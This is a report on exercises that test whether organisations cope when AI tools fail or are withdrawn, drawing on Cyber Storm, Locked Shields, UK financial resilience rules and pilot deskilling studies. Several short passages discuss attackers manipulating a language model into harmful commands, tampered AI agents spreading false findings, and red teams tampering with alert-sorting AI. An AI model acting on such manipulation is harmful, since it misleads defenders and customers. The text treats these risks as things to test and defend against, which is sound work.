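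A good argument against grading is that companies expecting a grade may ask for easier injects, rehearse the answers or hide their problems from observers. CISA would then lose the frank admissions that its current method produces. The organisers could reduce this risk by rating each organisation in private and publishing only totals. Company lawyers might still object, since even a private record of failure could come out in a lawsuit.

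### What is public about Cyber Storm X

CISA announced the tenth edition for autumn 2026, with 2,000 participants whose organisations range from large national companies to local utilities. The announcement lists "AI risks" among the sources of new threats, along with geopolitical activity and compromised edge devices, such as routers, that connect a network to the internet. It gives no exact date or scenario, and does not mention testing what players can do without AI.

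As of early December 2026, CISA appears to have published no findings from the tenth exercise. The after-action report on the ninth came out five months after the exercise, so a report on the tenth may not appear until spring 2027. If planning took as long as last time, the organisers settled the basic concept around mid-2025. Organisations have adopted a great deal of AI since then, so some of the players' most important tools may be newer than the scenario.

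Outages have also given CISA's leaders reason to want tests of fallback capacity. In mid-November 2026, flights across the United States stopped, Microsoft's Outlook email service failed around the world, and banks slowed down. Nick Andersen, the agency's acting director, said on 17 November that discussion of the many security flaws AI is finding had left building and testing for resilience "perhaps forgotten". *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026) reports that he wanted systems to withstand disruption from either a bad update or an attacker.

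Another CISA programme, CI Fortify, comes closer than Cyber Storm to a withdrawal exercise. In June 2026, the agency started a monthly online meeting where operators of essential services share lessons from exercises, according to NATA's *CISA Opens CI Fortify Technical Exchange Group* (2026). The topics include manual operation and a "Day Without SCADA". SCADA is the software utilities use to monitor and control pumps, valves or power lines remotely. A water company that practises without it has to send people out to read gauges and turn valves, much as the flood officers have to read reports themselves. An organisation that has run such a day already has most of what it needs to run one without AI. The meetings are closed, so outsiders cannot learn how the operators performed.

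### Tabletops about AI

CISA has also run exercises about AI itself through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry and other governments. CISA describes the first, held on 13 June 2024, as a four-hour tabletop exercise at a Microsoft office in Virginia with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. They discussed a simulated attack involving a system that used AI. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the published scenario included phishing messages written with the help of AI and an employee whom the attackers persuaded to download a malicious AI model.

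A second tabletop brought in AI companies and operators that were building AI into their own services. They tried out a draft handbook on how government and industry should work together after an AI security incident, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Both sessions were mainly about who should share what information with whom.

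Neither public account describes organisers taking AI away from the responders. In the first scenario, AI helped the attackers and gave them a way in. Victims of the malicious model would need to notice that something was wrong and stop using it, but in a tabletop nobody has to do the model's work afterwards. At the second session, the facilitator could have got useful answers by asking the operators which of their services would still run after three days without AI.

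*Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes a half-day exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 with 14 senior executives from technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the scenario, an enemy used AI to attack the Army's networks continuously during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific region, changing its methods faster than human defenders could respond. The Army asked the executives to identify existing AI tools that would help the defenders, and hoped to try out promising ones within 30 to 90 days. The session also covered older equipment, mismatched networks and policies that slow the adoption of AI. The Army's account does not mention the defenders losing their AI at any point.

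The Army's scenario makes losing AI tools more worrying, because if attacks change faster than people can respond, defenders cannot do the same work by hand more slowly. They may have to disconnect parts of the network and carry on with radios and paper, as militaries already plan to do. A useful follow-up question is how long the Army could operate that way and which networks it would cut first. Some of the companies in the room could also have explained what might make their own tools fail.

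### A withdrawal inject for Cyber Storm

The following inject is invented, but as in Cyber Storm, the control cell sends a message to people at their own desks. The players are the security team of a food distributor. Their AI assistant sorts alerts, which are security software's warnings about unusual activity, and dismisses the harmless ones.

The organisers prepare 700 alerts and know the right answer for each. The assistant has supposedly sorted 400 of them overnight, and the other 300 arrive during the exercise at 50 an hour. Ten of the 700 show a real break-in, including four that the assistant dismissed.

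| Part of the inject | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | Day 2, 10:00 |
| Sender | The control cell, playing the AI supplier's emergency desk |
| Recipient | The shift leader of the security team |
| Message | "Exercise message. An intruder got into your alert assistant at about 02:00. We have shut it down. We do not know when it will return or which of its answers are wrong." |
| Action behind the scenes | The distributor's own exercise planner blocks the players' access to the assistant |
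| Expected actions | By 10:10, the shift leader orders manual sorting and asks for more analysts. By 10:30, the team starts to recheck the alerts that the assistant dismissed after 02:00, beginning with the most important systems. By 11:00, somebody reports the incident to CISA and to the food industry's information-sharing centre. |
| What observers record | The time of each action and who ordered it; the number of alerts that the team sorts each hour, and how many it gets right; which of the ten signs of a break-in it finds, and when; any other AI tool that players use instead |
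| If nothing happens by 10:20 | The control cell, playing a warehouse manager, phones to say that the stock screens have locked |

Blocking the assistant makes its loss real for the players without putting the company at risk, provided that a separate shift keeps using it to guard the real network. If it were not blocked, players under pressure might use it to sort the practice alerts without the observers noticing. The observers also need to watch for other AI tools, because an analyst who pastes alerts into a chatbot on a phone is not showing what the team can do by hand, and may be sending confidential information to another company.

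The shift leader has to choose which work to leave undone. If the analysts can check 40 alerts an hour, they will get through 240 of the 700 in six hours, which is too few to cover the new alerts, let alone recheck the 400 old ones. A team that works in order of arrival will probably miss some signs of the break-in, while one that starts with the payment and warehouse systems has a better chance of finding them all. The organisers should also give the team a similar batch of alerts on the first day, with the assistant running, for comparison.

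Suppose the objective is to find all ten signs by 16:00. One team achieves it after checking 240 alerts, and another after checking 400 because it immediately called in an extra analyst. Both would earn one of the upper ratings, but the second team would cope better if the number of alerts doubled the next day. The hourly counts show this difference.

Unlike a single company, Cyber Storm's control cell could simultaneously send this inject to 50 organisations that use the same supplier, and ask the supplier's staff to sit in the simulation cell. The exercise would show how many customers call for help, how long they wait for an answer, and how many plan to hire the same few outside specialists. If any of the government analysts who receive the organisations' reports use the same assistant, the control cell should block it for them too.

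## Locked Shields, a live exercise with a score

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, Estonia, has run the live-fire exercise Locked Shields every year since 2010. Attackers break into the systems that the players are defending, and every team receives a score. In Cyber Storm, by contrast, the organisers tell players that a system has failed and do not grade how they respond.

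No public account describes the organisers taking AI tools away from a team. But some teams already defend with AI, and enough is known about the scoring to work out how losing it would affect a team's result.

### Defending Berylia

The April 2026 exercise had more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations in 16 teams, according to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). The first exercise had 60 people from four nations. Most teams now combine several countries, and they connect remotely to a network the organisers provide.

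Each team plays a rapid-reaction unit sent to help Berylia, an invented island state under attack from its neighbour, Crimsonia. The networks they defend have the same layout, so the organisers can compare the teams. In 2026 the networks included power grids, 5G, satellite and battle management systems and, for the first time, an election system. Teams had to withstand about 8,000 attacks in two days.

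The defenders are called the blue team, and the organisers work in four other teams. Red attacks, green builds and runs the network, and yellow follows the overall situation and assesses reports. White is the control cell, and some of its members play ordinary staff who use Berylia's systems and complain when something doesn't work.

Defenders get a day to study their network before the attacks begin. In 2018 each team looked after 140 machines running 1,425 services that the organisers monitored. Nobody can watch that many by hand, so teams rely on scripts and monitoring software, and increasingly on AI.

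### How teams earn points

CCDCOE sets the scoring weights each year. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė, 2022) reports that technical work usually carries 65 to 75 per cent of the points, with the rest for reporting, legal and media work. Keeping services running counts for as much as stopping attacks, because otherwise a team could protect its systems by switching them off.

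The averages below are for the 18 teams in the 2024 exercise. They come from Tammsoo's master's thesis, *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (2026), which draws on the organisers' final report.

| Category | How organisers score it | Average points, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Automated checks test whether each service works | 15,420 |
| Usability | People playing users try to do their work, and a team loses points for as long as a complaint stays open | 8,667 |
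| Successful attacks | A team loses points when red breaks into a website, network or computer | −8,938 |
| Forensics | Teams examine evidence files, and software marks most of the answers | 7,608 |
| Situation and threat reports | People grade reports from each phase of the exercise | 14,251 |
| Legal tasks | People grade answers to legal questions in the scenario | 12,226 |
| Media and communication | People grade the team's public statements and interviews | 5,192 |
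| Resets | A team loses points for restoring a machine to its original state | −350 |

The organisers can also add or subtract points at their discretion, for example to compensate a team for a fault in the exercise network. The average team earned about half of its positive points from reports, legal tasks and media work. That is a larger share than the weights suggest, largely because stopping an attack avoids a loss but earns no points. Language models write well, so a team that lost its AI might lose many of its points on written work rather than on technical defence.

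Pihelgas (2019), in *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises*, gives the availability formula that the organisers used in 2018. Each service has a weight W, which is higher for more important services, and an uptime U between 0 and 1. The team receives

points = W × W^(U−1), which equals W^U.

A service worth 1,000 points therefore earns about 500 if it is up 90 per cent of the time, and about 32 if it is up half the time. A service worth 10 points still earns about 8 if it is up 90 per cent of the time. The formula is harsh because real companies expect important systems to be up at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

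From 2021 the organisers replaced this formula with an S-shaped curve. They reasoned that users hardly mind a short outage, then quickly run out of patience, and finally stop caring whether a useless service is up 5 or 10 per cent of the time. Mäses and colleagues say more research is needed to learn whether real users react this way.

In 2025 the organisers changed the scoring again. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) describes the new system as "rewarding collaboration and resilience", but CCDCOE appears not to have published the weights or how it measures resilience. A team could earn resilience points for restoring a service quickly or for never losing it, and each approach would favour different preparation for the loss of AI.

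Outsiders also see few results. CCDCOE names only the top three teams, partly because details of the others could help hostile states find weak points, according to a Swiss participant interviewed in Eugster's *Second place at 'Locked Shields' with Switch* (2026). In the Spanish Defence Staff's *‘Locked Shields 25’ concludes as Spain-led ‘Blue Team 15’ is dissolved* (2025), the Spanish-led team reports keeping its systems more than 83 per cent operable throughout. Without the weights, nobody can convert that figure into points. Under the 2018 formula, a 1,000-point service that was up 83 per cent of the time would have earned only about 310 points.

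Scores also do not directly represent national readiness, according to Dan Ungureanu, who directs the exercise. He told SecurityWeek in *From 60 to 4,000* (2025) that this is because teams differ in make-up and goals each year and the exercise is short.

### AI among the defenders

Tammsoo interviewed members of four of the 2024 teams, labelled F, H, J and P, and found one use of a language model. The person handling user complaints for team P, which won, had a model write quick replies. The people playing users rated team P's service 13.88 out of 20, compared with about 17 for teams F and J. It is unclear whether the model lowered the score.

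Since 2021, researchers have planned something much more ambitious, a fully automated defending team. Dijk, Melella and colleagues (2025) describe a design for one in *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation*. Sensors collect network traffic, event logs and user complaints in a database. An AI engine interprets the data, and a control program selects a response. Other software carries it out, for instance by changing a firewall rule, restarting a machine or answering a complaint. Dijk and colleagues expect language models to help most with complaints, reports, faulty settings and combining clues from several sources. They also warn that these models make things up, and that a fully automated team has nobody to catch the mistakes.

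A joint AI research team from armasuisse (the Swiss defence procurement office), CCDCOE and the Netherlands Defence Academy tests these ideas in the partners' run, the final rehearsal for Locked Shields. The 2026 rehearsal, on 25 and 26 March, involved 16 teams and about 6,000 attacks. According to Pihelgas (2026), a member of the AI team who had earlier built the availability scoring, the team was exploring tools to sort large numbers of alerts, add information about the systems concerned, take over repetitive steps in investigations, and pick out the incidents most likely to affect availability, the largest technical source of points.

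Pihelgas concluded that the next step is probably several specialised AI agents working together rather than one general assistant. In one experiment, several machines had the same weakness, and the agent on each machine found it separately, at a different time. If the agents had shared their findings, they could have found it much sooner. Sharing would also make a tampered agent more dangerous, because the others might act on its false findings, and the defenders would then have to decide which agents to switch off.

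Pihelgas does not say how the AI team scored. According to the University of Tartu (2026), a joint team of the university and the Estonian Defence League won the rehearsal. An American student contest gives better evidence on ranking. Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 AI agents, with little help from its staff. They finished seventh of 11, against ten student teams of eight members each, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). AI models have improved since spring 2026, when the contest took place, so the ranking may already be out of date.

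The organisers still intend to go further. Ungureanu said in 2025 that their research was bringing them "one step closer to a fully automated Blue Team". *Automation of Cyber Defense*, by Meier, Francolla and Marvet, describes the goal as an AI team that can support human defenders or work independently. A fully automated team has no one who can carry on by hand, so for a withdrawal test the organisers would have to bring in people and see whether they could take over systems they had not set up.

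Some human teams already depend on AI. Alias Robotics, a company that sells AI for cyber defence, supplied one team in 2026 with an on-premises model. According to the company's *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* (2026), the model served more than 60 analysts and cut hard forensic tasks from 2–4 hours to 15–30 minutes. These figures come from the seller, but they give an idea of how much a team could lose if the model were withdrawn. If they are right, an analyst who loses the model with four hours left can finish one or two such tasks instead of eight to sixteen. The performance kept, meaning correct output without AI divided by correct output with it, would be about one eighth.

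The company also points out that a model on the premises is not vulnerable to outside outages. That protects the team from a failure at a cloud supplier, but not from a fault in its own servers or an intruder who tampers with the model.

### Cutting the AI halfway

If the organisers disabled a team's AI at the start of the second day, availability would probably fall, but the score would not show why. Under the 2018 formula, a 1,000-point service that ran perfectly on the first day and 80 per cent of the time on the second has an overall uptime of 90 per cent and earns about 500 points, the same as a service that ran 90 per cent of the time on both days.

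The second day's results alone would not settle this either, because the attackers usually try to steal or alter data first and leave attacks on availability to the final stages. A team that kept its AI would probably also lose uptime that day. The attackers also differ in skill, though the organisers train them together beforehand to reduce the difference.

According to Mäses and colleagues, teams usually cause their own downtime by protecting systems too aggressively. In 2024, for instance, team P's web filter blocked legitimate users, and team H's security settings blocked remote access to some machines. A team that lost its AI might lock down everything it could no longer watch. But if the AI had been blocking users by mistake, availability might rise without it.

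Team J went without part of its automation, though this is not visible in its score. Because of a misunderstanding, it never ran a script meant to stop attacks that work through users, and those attacks succeeded in the first phase. Yet it lost only 1,887 points to attacks on computers, the fewest of the four teams and about half the average. Tammsoo learned about the unused script by asking the team.

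Teams with similar totals can also have very different scores in individual categories. Team H finished with 55,069 points and team F with 54,003, although H lost about 3,200 more points to attacks and earned about 1,500 fewer for availability. H made up the difference mainly with its legal work, which earned about 5,000 points more than F's. H could still have finished ahead if it had lost its AI security tools but kept its lawyers.

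| Possible cause of a low score | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|
| The team lost its AI | It falls further than similar teams that kept theirs |
| The attacks became harder | All the teams fall at the same time |
| The team is weak | It was already behind on the first day |
| The team locked its systems down | Users complain, but few attacks succeed |
| The team met stronger attackers | A record of attempted attacks shows more or better ones |

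The organisers already collect some of the data they would need to measure the effect of withdrawing AI tools. In 2018 their scoring system logged 34 million checks over 16 hours, enough to compare each team's availability minute by minute before and after a withdrawal. Since around 2021 they have also recorded the grades given by human graders separately from the points those grades earn. Before that, a mark of 1,600 might have been half of the possible points, while a mark of 350 was almost perfect. With separate grades, the organisers could tell whether a team's reports got worse after the withdrawal or were just worth fewer points.

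The most valuable addition would be a comparison group. The organisers could choose eight of the 16 teams at random to lose their AI, then launch the same list of attacks against every team. Suppose that both groups average 96 per cent availability on the first day, and that on the second day the teams with AI fall to 90 per cent and the teams without it to 81. The six-point fall among the teams with AI comes from the harder attacks. The further nine-point fall among the teams without it is an estimate of the effect of losing AI, and the performance kept is 81 divided by 90, or 90 per cent.

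With only eight teams on each side, a few strong teams in one group could easily hide a moderate effect. The four teams in Tammsoo's thesis varied widely, losing between about 4,300 and 9,600 points to attacks. Comparing each team with its own first day reduces this problem, and having every team work both with and without AI, in different orders, reduces it further. The partners' run would be a better place to try this than the main event, because less prestige is at stake and an AI team already takes part.

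Observers would record each team's response to the loss, as in the Cyber Storm inject, and the most important services would have to meet a minimum service level. For example, Berylia's election system might have to accept votes again within 15 minutes of any failure. A team's score would not necessarily show whether it had kept the election running.

The timing of the cut matters because much of the automation runs at the start. Team P automated most of its first 30 minutes and then worked mainly by hand. If the organisers disabled the tools on the second day, the team's firewall rules and security settings would remain in place, so the cut would test how well people detect and respond to attacks without the tools. To test whether people could also secure the network without them, the cut would have to come before the attacks begin.

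A live-fire exercise can also test untrustworthy AI more naturally than a scripted one, because the red team can attack the AI itself. Dijk and colleagues mention the risk that an attacker manipulates a language model into issuing harmful commands. The organisers could add this attack to the red team's list, then use the red team's records to work out which of the AI's actions were false and how long the defenders took to notice.

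Repeating the test matters as much as its design. Dijk and colleagues complain that researchers can try out their tools at an exercise like this only about once a year, and ask for an environment where they can run the same attacks repeatedly. The Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus has been working on this since May 2025 with a company that builds practice networks, according to CybExer's *Advancing AI-Driven Cyber Defence with armasuisse’s Cyber-Defence Campus*. In such an environment, a team could face similar attacks with and without its AI several times a year, and Locked Shields could test whether the results hold under competitive pressure.

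### Playing for points

Scoring sometimes leads teams to do things that would not help in a real attack. Pihelgas describes teams that set up fake services to answer the organisers' checks, or replaced a working website with a static copy that looked the same. Teams could also have let the scoring server through their firewall and blocked everyone else. So the organisers disguised the checks as ordinary visitors, changed their internet addresses every five to ten minutes, and had software log in to an online shop and buy something. People acting as users catch some of the tricks that the software misses.

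Honest teams also adapt to the exercise. Team F isolated its web applications from the rest of the network instead of trying to repair every flaw in them, because the attackers know all the flaws in advance. One member said that repairing 19 out of 20 would be no better than repairing none. Isolation is a sound precaution anywhere, but real attackers may never find the twentieth flaw, so repairing the other 19 could still help outside the exercise. Team F's websites stayed up during the exercise but remained open to vandalism and data leaks. Team P, which won, told Tammsoo that the expectations for reports in the exercise differ from normal practice.

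As long as nobody takes AI away, a team that prepares for what earns points has reason to spend the winter improving its AI tools rather than practising without them. Its score may then rise each year while its fallback capacity falls.

The argument for scoring is that it gets teams to prepare. Pihelgas argues that motivating participants is a challenge and that competition helps. In 2021 the organisers tried to give teams individual feedback without publishing a general ranking, but most teams posted their totals in the shared chat, so everyone could work out the ranking anyway.

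The 2024 teams partly support this. Teams J and P set out to win, while F and H put more emphasis on teaching newcomers. P held two large rehearsals. J met weekly and found in rehearsals that some of the previous year's scripts no longer worked. J and P both scored more than 62,000 points, and F and H about 55,000. But these are only four teams, and Tammsoo interviewed them about nine months later. J and P may also have had better people, and more than half of H's members were new.

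If points lead teams to rehearse, the organisers can use them to make teams rehearse without AI, provided they choose carefully what to reward. It would be better to award points for the work teams do after the cut, and to use the share of their performance that they keep only in the after-action report. Scoring that share would be a mistake, because a team could raise it by doing badly while it still had its AI.

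The organisers should cut off AI tools at an unpredictable time, for the same reason they vary the timing of availability checks. If the cut always came at noon on the second day, teams would have their AI draft the afternoon's reports and commands in the morning. Awarding points for working without AI would also give players a reason to hide AI tools on their own laptops and phones.

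## Financial sector simulations and the limit on tolerable disruption

Locked Shields scores compare teams with each other but don't measure whether any team did well enough to keep Berylia running. UK financial regulation does require a standard of that kind. Banks, insurers and payment companies must decide in advance how much disruption to each important service would be too much, and must be able to stay within that limit, called an impact tolerance, in a severe incident.

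### An impact tolerance for payments

Two regulators apply the rules, which took effect in March 2022. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers. A firm first lists the services whose failure could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten the firm or the financial system. For each service, it sets a limit at the point where the harm would become intolerable. The limit must include a length of time and can include other measures, such as the number of customers affected. The firm then tests whether it could stay within the limit in severe but plausible scenarios. It must assume that the disruption has already happened, so it does not need to estimate how likely each cause is.

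The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the financial system as a whole, also has an impact tolerance for payments. In 2021 the committee set the tolerance at the end of the day on which a payment is due, and has since revised it.

Suppose a bank sends 500 large payments an hour from 09:00 to 17:00, many for people buying a house that day. An AI system must check each payment for signs of fraud before the bank releases it. Under the bank's impact tolerance, every payment must leave by 18:00 on the day it is due. If the AI stops, 20 trained staff can each check 12 payments an hour, or 240 in total.

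| AI stops at | Payments still to come | Staff can check by 18:00 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 3,000 | 1,680 | Fail, with 1,320 payments late |
| 15:00 | 1,000 | 720 | Fail, with 280 payments late |
| 16:30 | 250 | 360 | Pass |

The staff work at 48 per cent of the AI's rate in every row, but they pass only if the AI fails late in the day. An exercise that cut the AI at 16:30 would therefore make the bank overconfident. Managers can also use the tolerance to work out how many staff they need. To clear 3,000 payments in seven hours, the bank would need a minimum service level of about 430 checks an hour, which takes 36 trained staff instead of 20.

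A time limit works less well when the AI is still running but can't be trusted. If the system began to clear fraudulent payments, every payment would leave on time and the bank would pass the test while its customers lost money. The bank would need a second measure, such as a cap on the amount it sends to fraudsters. The time limit could also push staff to trust the AI again too soon, because that is the quickest way to meet it. The FCA's rules do not require a firm to resume a service within its tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to customers.

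A firm also sets its own tolerance for disruption, so a generous limit makes the test easier to pass. Supervisors can challenge the limit, but outsiders usually cannot see it.

### Rehearsing the loss of a cloud company

In October 2026, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, through which financial firms and the UK authorities jointly prepare for disruption, ran an industry-wide simulation. It examined the effects of disruption to a global cloud company's services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). This appears to be the exercise the Bank of England calls SIMEX 26. As of early December, neither the group nor the Bank seems to have published a list of participants, a detailed scenario or any findings.

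Earlier simulations give some idea of the scale and of how long the findings may take to appear. The exercise on 9 November 2018 simulated a long and widespread cyberattack, and the organisers published their main findings more than ten months later in the Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019). The 2022 exercise lasted two days and involved 50 regulated firms, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 22* (2022). The next exercise simulated an infrastructure failure so serious that the whole sector would have to shut down and restart, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024).

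The cloud scenario is the closest of the four to a withdrawal of AI tools, because a bank that lost its cloud company would probably lose some of its AI as well. It is unclear whether the organisers told the players this. If they did not, a player could have planned to handle the extra customer calls with an AI assistant that would also have been down. A real failure at Google Cloud disrupted several UK banks in the same month (King, 2026, *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*).

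The Bank is also using the scenario in a stress test. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page gives April 2026 as the launch date and summer 2027 for the findings. In the Bank's two previous tests of this kind, firms estimated how a disruption would affect them, and in the 2024 test they also submitted data and discussed their responses at workshops, but neither test required anyone to do the work of a failed system. Large firms take part voluntarily and in rotation. The Bank describes the test as exploratory, so although UK firms have a legal pass mark, they do not formally pass or fail the Bank's main test of the whole sector.

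Running a simulation and a stress test on aligned scenarios still let the Bank compare what firms predicted with what their staff did in October. If a bank estimated that it could check payments by hand for two days but its team ran into trouble by the first afternoon, the estimate was wrong, and its other estimates based on the same assumptions may have been wrong too.

In the 2022 stress test, a disruption corrupted the data in a retail payments scheme. The Bank concluded that firms need ways to reduce the harm from a failed payment as well as another way to deliver it. This applies to AI too. A bank might, for example, give credit to customers whose money has not arrived. In the invented bank, staff could check the payments for house purchases first and offer short loans to other customers whose payments would be late. The late payments would still miss the tolerance, but fewer people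 would suffer. An exercise that counts only checked payments would not measure this benefit.

### When every bank switches to the same backup

An impact tolerance applies to a single firm, and a plan that works for one firm may fail when its competitors do the same thing. This became clear in the Defence, Security and Resilience Lab, an exercise that the FCA ran with the Ministry of Defence for about 120 leaders from finance, government and defence. In the scenario, attackers sent false satellite navigation signals across a region and launched a cyberattack on a cable landing station, while several undersea cables were damaged. Many of the plans that firms had made on their own failed once the simulated attack began, according to YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026), which reports a speech by the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi.

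The FCA found that firms understood their own weaknesses but were less sure of the risks they shared with competitors. It asked them to check whether their backups could cope if competitors all turned to the same supplier at once. This risk clearly applies to AI suppliers. Suppose ten banks each send a million requests an hour to one AI company, and each has successfully tested a switch to a second company with spare capacity for three million an hour. Each test is accurate, but if the first company fails, the second can serve only three of the ten banks. GitLab's undersized backup was a similar shortage within a single company.

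No bank can find this out alone, because it does not know its competitors' plans or its supplier's spare capacity. Regulators are better placed since July 2026, when the UK began to designate critical suppliers to the financial sector. They can now gather information from these suppliers and test their resilience, while each bank stays responsible for the services it buys. The first four were Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, according to Claims Journal's *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others* (2026), and the Treasury later added five more. YAC News names four of the five, including Bloomberg and a BlackRock company. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the eight named, although banks can also use AI models through some designated companies' clouds. If a supplier of AI models is outside the regime, regulators would have to rely on the banks to find out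 how much spare capacity it has.

### AI as the attacker or as the lost tool

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that the growing capabilities of frontier AI, the most advanced models, are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It also says that AI is tying firms more closely together through shared technologies and providers, and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents. An exercise on frontier AI could therefore involve attackers who use it, banks that lose access to it, or AI that does something harmful inside a bank.

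The Bank has confirmed that its 2027 stress test will include a frontier AI scenario, and that financial authorities will practise coordinating their responses to several simultaneous frontier AI incidents in December 2026. Business Quarter describes the stress test as covering sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause, which suggests that AI is the attacker. But it also mentions "AI-related operational disruption" and how firms restore their services, so the scenario could include firms losing their own AI tools. The wording for the December exercise points more clearly to cyberattacks. Its participants are the authorities, so it will probably reveal little about how well banks can work without AI.

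Other official statements have a similar focus. According to the same account, 88 per cent of firms that answered the Bank and the FCA expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. The question was about AI's capabilities in cyberattack and defence, so a bank that depends heavily on one AI supplier could answer "low" without contradiction. UK Finance (2026), the industry's trade body, took the Bank's July report to mean that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk.

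The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, is also planning tabletop exercises about frontier AI. Its finance ministers approved them in October 2026, according to *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026). The G7's cyber experts had already finished a cross-border exercise on 18 May 2026 and adopted a long-term strategy to hold such exercises more often (Bank of Canada, 2026). Although Sellers's headline presents AI as the attacker and a tabletop could not measure fallback capacity, the exercises could still settle practical questions that no single country can answer, such as who would tell the others if a government ordered an AI company to withdraw a model that banks in all seven countries used.

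| Exercise | Role of AI, going by public descriptions |
|---|---|
| UK cloud simulation, October 2026 | Not mentioned; banks would probably lose AI tools that run on the failed cloud |
| UK authorities' exercise, December 2026 | Probably the attacker |
| UK stress test, 2027 | The attacker, and possibly the lost tool |
| G7 tabletops | The attacker |
| Quantum Dawn VIII, a US industry exercise | Both the attacker's method and the defenders' tool, as a topic of discussion |

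The last row comes from *Cybersecurity Exercise*, an account by SIFMA, the trade association for US securities firms. It describes AI as a capability that defenders can use, but does not go on to discuss what they would do without it.

An exercise on AI attacks could easily test whether banks can work without their AI, because an attack is one of the most likely reasons a bank would switch it off. In the 2027 stress test, the Bank could add a scenario in which attackers have broken into a company whose fraud-checking AI many banks use, and nobody knows which payments it has wrongly cleared since the morning. Each bank would then have to estimate how many payments its staff could recheck before the end of the day. In the December exercise, the authorities could discuss whether to extend the payments day if several banks stopped checking payments at the same time, and who would decide.

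The UK also has a method that could test how firms cope with untrustworthy AI in practice. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* describes CBEST, a programme of simulated attacks that sends accredited testers to break into a firm's live systems and records whether the firm detects them. The Bank is updating it to reflect what attackers can now do. If the testers could also tamper, under strict limits, with the AI that sorts a firm's alerts, the firm would learn how long its staff took to notice. The testers' records would show which outputs were false, as the attackers' records do at Locked Shields.

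### Confidence without a test

In July 2026, KPMG, a consultancy that sells such services, surveyed bank executives about AI disruption. More than 90 per cent expected their bank to withstand a large disruption, but over 25 per cent had never run a test, so at least 15 per cent were confident without having run one. About half had run one test, so fewer than about a quarter could have run more. Few banks would therefore know whether they had fixed the problems their first test revealed.

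KPMG has a commercial interest in finding that banks test too little, and a survey of executives cannot establish how a bank would perform. "One test" could also mean anything from a two-hour discussion to a day without the AI. But findings from two exercises are consistent with the survey. SIFMA concluded from Quantum Dawn VIII that the US sector was confident in its resilience, but that some firms still needed to better understand risks that affect the whole system. The FCA reached a similar finding about shared risks from an exercise in which firms saw their own plans fail.

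Firms in the FCA's exercise also told the regulator that they wanted more certainty about threats before they spent more on defences, which Rathi called an instinct to delay. They do not need that certainty to prepare for the loss of AI tools. The invented bank must send 3,000 payments by 18:00 whether its fraud checker stops because of a cut cable, an attack or a government order, and it could test on any quiet day whether its staff can check 430 payments an hour.

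## Pilots and doctors tested without their automation

The invented bank assumes that each of its 20 trained staff can check 12 payments an hour. They may have reached that speed when they checked payments every day, but nobody knows how much of that speed they would keep after two years of watching an AI do the work. Deskilling is hard to see while the automation is running. Researchers have looked for it by testing airline pilots in a simulator with the automation off, and by counting what doctors find on days when they work without AI.

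### Flying a 747 without its computers

The best-known pilot study is *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014). The researchers recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged about 17,800 flying hours. Each spent roughly five hours in a NASA simulator, with Memphis as the destination because few of the pilots had ever flown there. A copilot working for the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

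On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets the engine power, and the flight director calculates the control movements needed and shows them to the pilot. The flight management computer follows the route and prepares the aircraft for each leg. Casner and colleagues removed these systems in stages. They first tested hand flying, with the computer still supplying the route, and counted a miss whenever a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or well off the assigned course.

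During the arrival, the pilots missed 5 of 144 targets with all the automation on, 16 when they steered by hand with the flight director's help, and 13 when they flew from the basic instruments alone. Casner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these conditions and described the pilots as a little rusty. With only 16 pilots, a moderate decline could have gone undetected. The pilots did worse when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions they missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with 2 of 32 in the other. The article's table lists the worse result under flying without the flight director, but a sentence in the text reverses the two conditions.

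Then the researchers took away the flight management computer, and the pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 flew to it. They had more trouble keeping track of the flight after that. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart. Seven misjudged where to give up the landing, three went below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Four read out a lower altitude from the chart but did not descend to it. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

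"You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science, describing how pilots keep their position in mind. The pilots remembered how to use the equipment but had trouble checking where they were and deciding what had to happen next, which the computer normally does for them.

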